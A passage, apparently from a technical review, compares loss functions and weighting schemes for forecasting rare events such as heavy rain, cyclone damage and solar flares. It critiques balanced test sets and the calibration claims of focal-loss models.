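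| Event frequency | Hours ahead | Discrimination, direct | Discrimination, full distribution | Logarithmic score, direct | Logarithmic score, full distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1 | 0.971 | 0.975 | 0.075 | 0.069 |
| 4% | 6 | 0.934 | 0.942 | 0.104 | 0.093 |
| 0.4% | 1 | 0.954 | 0.972 | 0.025 | 0.018 |
| 0.4% | 6 | 0.872 | 0.941 | 0.031 | 0.019 |

The two approaches perform similarly for events that occur 4% of the time. For events that occur 0.4% of the time, forecast six hours ahead, the direct model's discrimination drops to 0.872 while the other model's stays at 0.941. The direct model's logarithmic score is also worse than the score of about 0.026 from always forecasting a 0.4% chance. The improvement in discrimination matters because rescaling the direct model's probabilities with an order-preserving map could not have produced it. Wind forecasts at 278 stations showed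 the same pattern.

The result does not contradict Ayzel and Heistermann's finding in favour of training on the threshold, because their regression model forecast only a single amount close to the mean, whereas a full distribution gives the chance of heavy rain separately from the mean.

For rain, the advantage came mainly from the direct model getting worse. The full-distribution model separated rare events from other hours about as well as it did common ones, whereas for wind it improved as events got rarer. Baggio and Muzy suggest that the inputs distinguish wet hours from dry ones better than they distinguish extreme rain from moderate rain. If so, training on moderate rain can only partly help a model predict downpours.

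The events are also milder than most flood warnings require, since a frequency of 0.4% means about 35 hours a year at each station. The scores combine the test data with the validation data used to decide when to stop training, so they may overstate how well both approaches perform. Days were assigned to training and testing at random, so a storm lasting past midnight could appear in both.

The choice among the candidate distributions mattered little. Replacing the lognormal with an inverse Gaussian gave similar results for rain, and a Weibull was slightly worse. Baggio and Muzy warn that a distribution with the wrong kind of tail could remove the advantage over direct training, and the risk grows at thresholds exceeded too rarely for the mismatch to show in the data.

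## Applying the methods to other rare, continuous targets

Cyclone damage, river floods and solar flares resemble rain in that most values are small and the few large ones matter most. Before giving the large values of such a target more weight, a developer should decide why they need it. Errors on large values may harm users more, large values may be more common when the model is used than in the training data, or the model may learn too little from its few large cases. The same weights can address any of these problems, but each needs different checks and corrections.

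| Claim | What to check | What to do with the forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on large values cost more | The user's average cost over all cases | Keep them, but don't present them as means |
| Large values will be commoner in use | How often they occur where the model will be used | Keep them if the assumed frequency is right, otherwise convert them to the right one |
| The model learns rare cases poorly | Whether it ranks cases better than an unweighted model | Recalibrate them on held-out data with natural frequencies |

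*OmniCyRisk* (2026), which forecasts the impacts of tropical cyclones on individual counties, justifies its weights by cost. It trains on log₁₀(1 + impact) and multiplies the squared error by 5 whenever the forecast is too low. This weight depends on the forecast as well as the outcome, so Gneiting's theorem doesn't cover it. If *Z* is the transformed target, the best forecast *x* satisfies

5 × E[max(*Z* − *x*, 0)] = E[max(*x* − *Z*, 0)].

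This rule raises the forecast for the example day from 1.8 to 6.4 mm when applied to plain rainfall. When applied to the logarithm, it gives only 1.6 mm, because most of the penalty offsets the logarithm's low bias.

Taking the logarithm also makes the weight apply to relative rather than absolute error. Suppose a cyclone damages 1,000 buildings. Forecasts of 100 and 10,000 are about equally wrong on the log scale, so the heavier weight on low forecasts makes the loss five times as large for 100, even though that forecast is off by 900 buildings and the other by 9,000. The quantile loss suits a user better if the harm from an error grows with each building.

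If weights are meant to make the training data match the population where the forecasts will be used, each value's weight should equal its frequency in that population divided by its frequency in the training data. By this rule, the Hong Kong weights would be correct only if rates of 30 mm per hour or more covered 9.7% of pixels in use, instead of the 0.42% they cover in the training data, which rainfall records could easily refute.

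Even with the right frequencies, using such weights assumes that the conditions preceding a given amount of rain stay the same. Suppose a wetter climate doubles the number of days like the example day. Heavy rain becomes more common overall, but each of these days still has a 2% chance of 50 mm. A model that can identify such days from its inputs needs no new weights, and adding them would make it overestimate the risk.

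Carpenter and colleagues justify HRRRCast's loss weights partly as a remedy for poor learning, because more than 90% of their training samples are low-threshold events. They also object that squared error trains a model to forecast the mean. This second argument is about which quantity the model should forecast. Recalibrating the output as a mean would undo any change the weights made to that quantity, but it would preserve any improvement in how the model ranks cases.

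### Training for a balanced population

Machine-learning researchers call this problem imbalanced regression, and an influential part of their work assumes that the test data are distributed differently from the training data. *Delving into Deep Imbalanced Regression* (Yang, Zha and colleagues, 2021) defines the task as learning from uneven data and performing well on a test set that covers the whole range of values evenly. One of its datasets has 191,500 photographs of faces labelled by age, with between 1 and 7,149 photographs for each year of age. Plain inverse-frequency weighting would therefore give a photograph of the rarest age 7,149 times the weight of a photograph of the most common age.

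Yang and colleagues argue that such counts overstate the shortage, because a network can learn about 80-year-olds from the faces of people aged 79 and 81. They trained the same kind of network on 100 unordered image categories and on 100 ages, matching the number of examples per label across the two datasets. The correlation between error and number of examples was −0.76 for the categories but only −0.47 for the ages.

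Their remedy, label distribution smoothing, averages each count with its neighbours before inverting it. If ages 79, 80 and 81 have 40, 2 and 40 photographs, averaging with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ gives age 80 an effective count of 21, so its loss weight falls from 1/2 to 1/21. The correlation between error and the smoothed counts was −0.83. For rainfall, smoothing across zero would add some of the many dry cases to the count for light rain and give light rain too little weight.

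Yang and colleagues also smooth the network's internal features between neighbouring target values. Without this step, the features for age 30 were closer to those for age 1 than to those for age 17, apparently because the training data had too few photographs of small children.

Later work builds on these ideas. *Highly Imbalanced Regression with Tabular Data in SEP and Other Applications* (2025), which covers energetic particles from the Sun among other targets, sorts recent methods into resampling, label smoothing, feature adjustment and weighted losses. *Model-agnostic Mitigation Strategies of Data Imbalance for Regression* (2025) points out that inverse-density weights grow without limit as the density approaches zero, so Yang and colleagues had to clip the density separately for each dataset. The 2026 method described earlier among the safeguards for training avoids unlimited weights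 by scaling them all to between 0 and 1.

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced MSE for Imbalanced Visual Regression*, replaced the weights with a loss that accounts for the training distribution. The network's output *x* is the centre of a bell curve *N*(*y*; *x*, σ²), which describes the possible outcomes in a balanced population. Multiplying the curve by *p*(*y*), the frequency of each value in the training data, and rescaling the result gives the matching distribution for the training population. The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the observed value under that distribution. Apart from a term that doesn't depend on *x*, it equals

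−log *N*(*y*; *x*, σ²) + log ∫ *N*(*z*; *x*, σ²) *p*(*z*) d*z*.

The first term acts like squared error, and the second penalises outputs close to common values. In use, the model skips the conversion and outputs *x*.

Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero shows that a perfectly trained model would output the *x* for which the mean of the converted distribution equals the ordinary conditional mean E[*Y*]. Because the mean of the converted distribution always rises with *x*, the best output for a single target and a fixed σ depends only on E[*Y*] and rises with it. If every day were like the example day and σ were 15 mm, the best output would be 20.2 mm, and converting it back would give 1.8 mm.

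A developer could get the same balanced forecasts by training on squared error and rescaling the output, if the network learns equally well under both losses. A developer who already has a model trained with the balanced loss can use the conversion to recover forecasts for natural frequencies.

### Why balanced tests favour these methods

Large values are far more common in a balanced test set than in reality. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of days with 0, 10 and 50 mm, all with the same inputs as the example day. A constant forecast of 20 mm then has a mean squared error of 467, against 798 for a forecast of 1.8 mm. At natural frequencies the errors are 386 and 54.8, so the forecast that does better on the balanced test has about seven times the error in use.

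Balancing the test set also makes false alarms look less common. The earlier model with 12 hits, 8 misses and 12 false alarms in 1,000 days has a false alarm ratio of 0.50. In a test with 500 event days and 500 other days, the same model would have 300 hits and about six false alarms, for a ratio of 0.02.

Published results show the same effect. Yang and colleagues, and later Ren and colleagues, estimated the distance to objects in indoor photographs and tested on equal numbers of pixels at each distance. The table gives the root-mean-square errors. The last column shows how large the share of rare distances must be for each method to have a lower overall error than ordinary training. This share is calculated from the errors for common and rare distances, without the group in between.

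| Training | All test pixels | Common distances | Rare distances | Share of rare distances needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.477 | 0.591 | 2.123 | – |
| Smoothed weights | 1.387 | 0.671 | 1.954 | 13% |
| Smoothed features | 1.442 | 0.615 | 2.059 | 10% |
| Both | 1.338 | 0.670 | 1.880 | 9% |
| Balanced squared error | 1.251 | 0.692 | 1.703 | 7% |

All four methods beat ordinary training on the balanced test, where rare distances make up about 42% of the pixels, judging from the errors. If rare distances made up 5% of the pixels in practice, all four would probably do worse than ordinary training.

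Ren and colleagues scored age estimates for the same test photographs in two ways. Their loss reduced the mean absolute error from 13.92 to 12.66 years when every part of the age range counted equally, but raised it slightly, from 8.06 to 8.12 years, when every photograph counted equally.

Retraining only the network's last layer with smoothed weights avoided this trade-off, reducing both errors, to 13.09 and 7.79 years. This may reflect better learning, though the second round of training could also have helped. Yang and colleagues built the test set to be roughly balanced, so neither result shows how the methods would do on a natural mix of ages.

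A balanced test is still the right choice when the goal is equal accuracy across the range, as with an age estimator that should work as well for children as for adults. A warning service needs to be tested on data in which events occur as often as they do in reality, because its users have to deal with every false alarm.

### Penalising low forecasts more than high ones

*ExtremeCast* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trains a global weather model with a milder asymmetric loss than *OmniCyRisk*. The model forecasts temperature, wind, humidity and pressure, but not rain. The loss adds a penalty when the observed value is in the top or bottom tenth and the forecast is not extreme enough. The paper's derivation multiplies the squared error by 100/81, or about 1.23, but its final formula squares that factor, which gives about 1.52. If both wet outcomes on the example day counted as extreme, the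 best forecast would rise from 1.8 mm to 2.2 mm with the first factor or 2.6 mm with the second.

Xu and colleagues, like Hunt, argue that squared error suits only data that follow a bell curve. Their loss, unlike Hunt's, moves the forecast away from the mean. They derived the factor from an assumed forecast error of about 10%, not from anyone's costs.

The parts of the system were tested on forecasts five days ahead. One part, ExBooster, needs no training. It adds random noise to 50 copies of a forecast map, which widens the range of values, and then assigns the new values to the pixels in their original order. The table also includes a diffusion model that adds detail. The extremal dependency index scores forecasts of rare events, with 1 as the best value.

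| Version | Relative error of high wind quantiles | Extremal dependency index, strongest 0.5% of winds |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | −0.120 | 0.430 |
| Asymmetric loss | −0.079 | 0.516 |
| Asymmetric loss and ExBooster | −0.037 | 0.577 |
| Diffusion and ExBooster, without the asymmetric loss | −0.030 | 0.578 |
| All three | −0.012 | 0.606 |

The asymmetric loss raised the index by 0.086 on its own but by only 0.028 when the other two parts were present. ExBooster added 0.061 to the version with the asymmetric loss. It keeps the order of the values within each map, so part of the improvement came from larger values rather than better placement. The comparison doesn't include false alarm counts or root-mean-square error. Xu and colleagues report root-mean-square error only for the complete system, where it is close to that of other leading models.

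Later losses made the penalty depend on how extreme the observation is. In West Africa, Sagna and colleagues used one such loss, which Doury and colleagues developed in 2024. Its penalty for a forecast that is too low is at most twice the absolute error, so it can raise the forecast only to an amount that rain has at least a one-in-three chance of reaching. On the example day, the best forecast under this loss is still 0 mm. This helps explain why the networks Sagna and colleagues trained still forecast too little heavy rain.

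### Supplying an assumed tail

No weight can help if the training data contain no extreme cases. In 180 independent days, the chance of missing a one-in-a-thousand-day event altogether is 84%. Chang and Sapsis (2025), in *Extreme Event Aware (η-) Learning*, address this by telling the model how often extremes of each size should occur. Their loss is

squared error + λ × *W*₁(forecast maxima, assumed maxima),

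where *W*₁ is the Wasserstein distance. For two lists of equal length, it is the average gap between their values after sorting. The method resembles the distribution matching of Cao and colleagues, but the reference can be a theoretical distribution instead of the observed maps.

The main test was rainfall downscaling, which turns coarse maps into detailed ones. The maps came from the ERA5-Land reanalysis, covered part of the central and south-eastern United States, and showed how much rain fell in each cell's wettest hour of the day. Chang and Sapsis trained the model on 180 pairs of coarse and detailed maps from half a year, then evaluated it on 9,044 days over 25 years. In the first experiment, they took the assumed tail from the true maxima of all 25 years, so the model had the best possible information.

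The forecast maxima then closely matched the true distribution, whereas ordinary training missed the tail completely. But the root-mean-square error rose from 2.878 to 3.112, and by 10% on the 5% of days with the highest maxima, so even on those days the extra rain did not improve accuracy cell by cell. In one example map, the model forecast an extreme that did not occur.

Chang and Sapsis showed why in a simpler artificial test, where they hid one peak from the training data and trained 20 networks that differed only in their random starting points. The networks put the missing peak in widely different places, because the assumed distribution contains no information about location.

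To test the effect of a wrong assumption, they built a deliberately heavier tail and moved the assumed tail towards it, beyond it, or in the opposite direction. A shift of 0 would be the true tail and a shift of 1 the heavier one:

| Shift of the assumed tail | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|
| −1 (too light) | 2.93 |
| −0.5 | 2.97 |
| 0.5 | 3.19 |
| 1.5 | 3.42 |
| 2 (much too heavy) | 3.53 |

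The error rose by 21% across the sweep. It was lowest with a tail that was too light, so a developer can't find the right tail by minimising root-mean-square error. The assumed tail needs separate evidence, such as a longer rainfall record. Chang and Sapsis describe the maps from the heavier tail as scenarios that depend on that assumption. An engineer could use them to test a drainage system against unprecedented rain, but they are not a basis for warnings.

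### Solar flares

Solar flares are another rare event defined by a threshold on a continuous quantity, X-ray brightness. In *EVEREST*, Žilinskas, Shorten and Mareček (2026) trained a transformer neural network to forecast them from magnetic measurements of active regions on the Sun. The hardest task was forecasting flares of class M5 or stronger within 72 hours. Only 104 of 71,729 test windows (0.145%) were followed by such a flare, and because the windows overlap, these represent fewer than 104 independent events.

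The model had a hit rate of 0.966 and a false alarm ratio of 0.27. Its Peirce score, the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, was 0.966, compared with 0.729 for the strongest earlier model. The expected calibration error was 0.016, which is 11 times the event frequency of 0.145%. Žilinskas and colleagues call this strong calibration, but forecasting 0.145% for every window would give no calibration error and a Brier score of 0.0014, slightly better than the model's 0.002.

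They also measured calibration error separately for windows with a flare (0.42) and without one (0.0097). Splitting cases by outcome cannot test calibration, because the observed frequency is then always 1 or 0. However, the second error means that windows without a flare received an average probability of about 1%. If the forecasts were calibrated, those probabilities would imply nearly 700 flare windows, but the whole test set had only 104.

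The training loss probably explains much of this excess. Its main part is the focal loss, which multiplies the cross-entropy by (1 − *q*)^γ for events and *q*^γ for non-events, where *q* is the reported probability. Cases that the model already forecasts well then count for little. With their standard setting of γ = 2, the *q* that minimises the expected focal loss for a true probability *p* satisfies

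*p*/(1 − *p*) = [*q*²/(1 − *q*) − 2*q* log(1 − *q*)] ÷ [(1 − *q*)²/*q* − 2(1 − *q*) log *q*].

This turns a true probability of 1% into a reported 15%, and a true 98% into about 81%. All eight windows with reported probabilities above 80% were followed by flares. Because the relation preserves order, a developer can recalibrate the forecasts on held-out data without changing their ranking.

Žilinskas and colleagues also compared two warning cutoffs for a user to whom a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm:

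| Cutoff | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 92 | 12 | 45 | 285 |
| 0.24 | 104 | 0 | 115 | 115 |

The formula converts a reported 24% to a true chance of about 4.3%, close to the 4.8% cutoff implied by these costs. The agreement may be partly luck, since the full loss has three other parts.

One of those parts fits an extreme-value distribution to the network's highest outputs rather than to the brightness of flares. The model learns only whether a flare crossed the threshold. Rainfall results by Baggio and Muzy suggest that learning the full range of brightness could help with the rarest flares, but this hasn't been tested here.

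In a separate comparison with shorter training, replacing the focal loss with plain cross-entropy reduced the Peirce score from 0.746 to 0.209. It also reduced the calibration error from 0.011 to 0.0023 and left the Brier score at 0.0013. Much of the fall in the Peirce score may come from the search for the best cutoff, which covered only 0.10 to 0.90. For calibrated probabilities, the best cutoff for this score is the event frequency, 0.00145, so the search excluded the cutoffs at which the cross-entropy model should do best. Repeating the search down to 0.0001 would show how much the focal loss improves the score.
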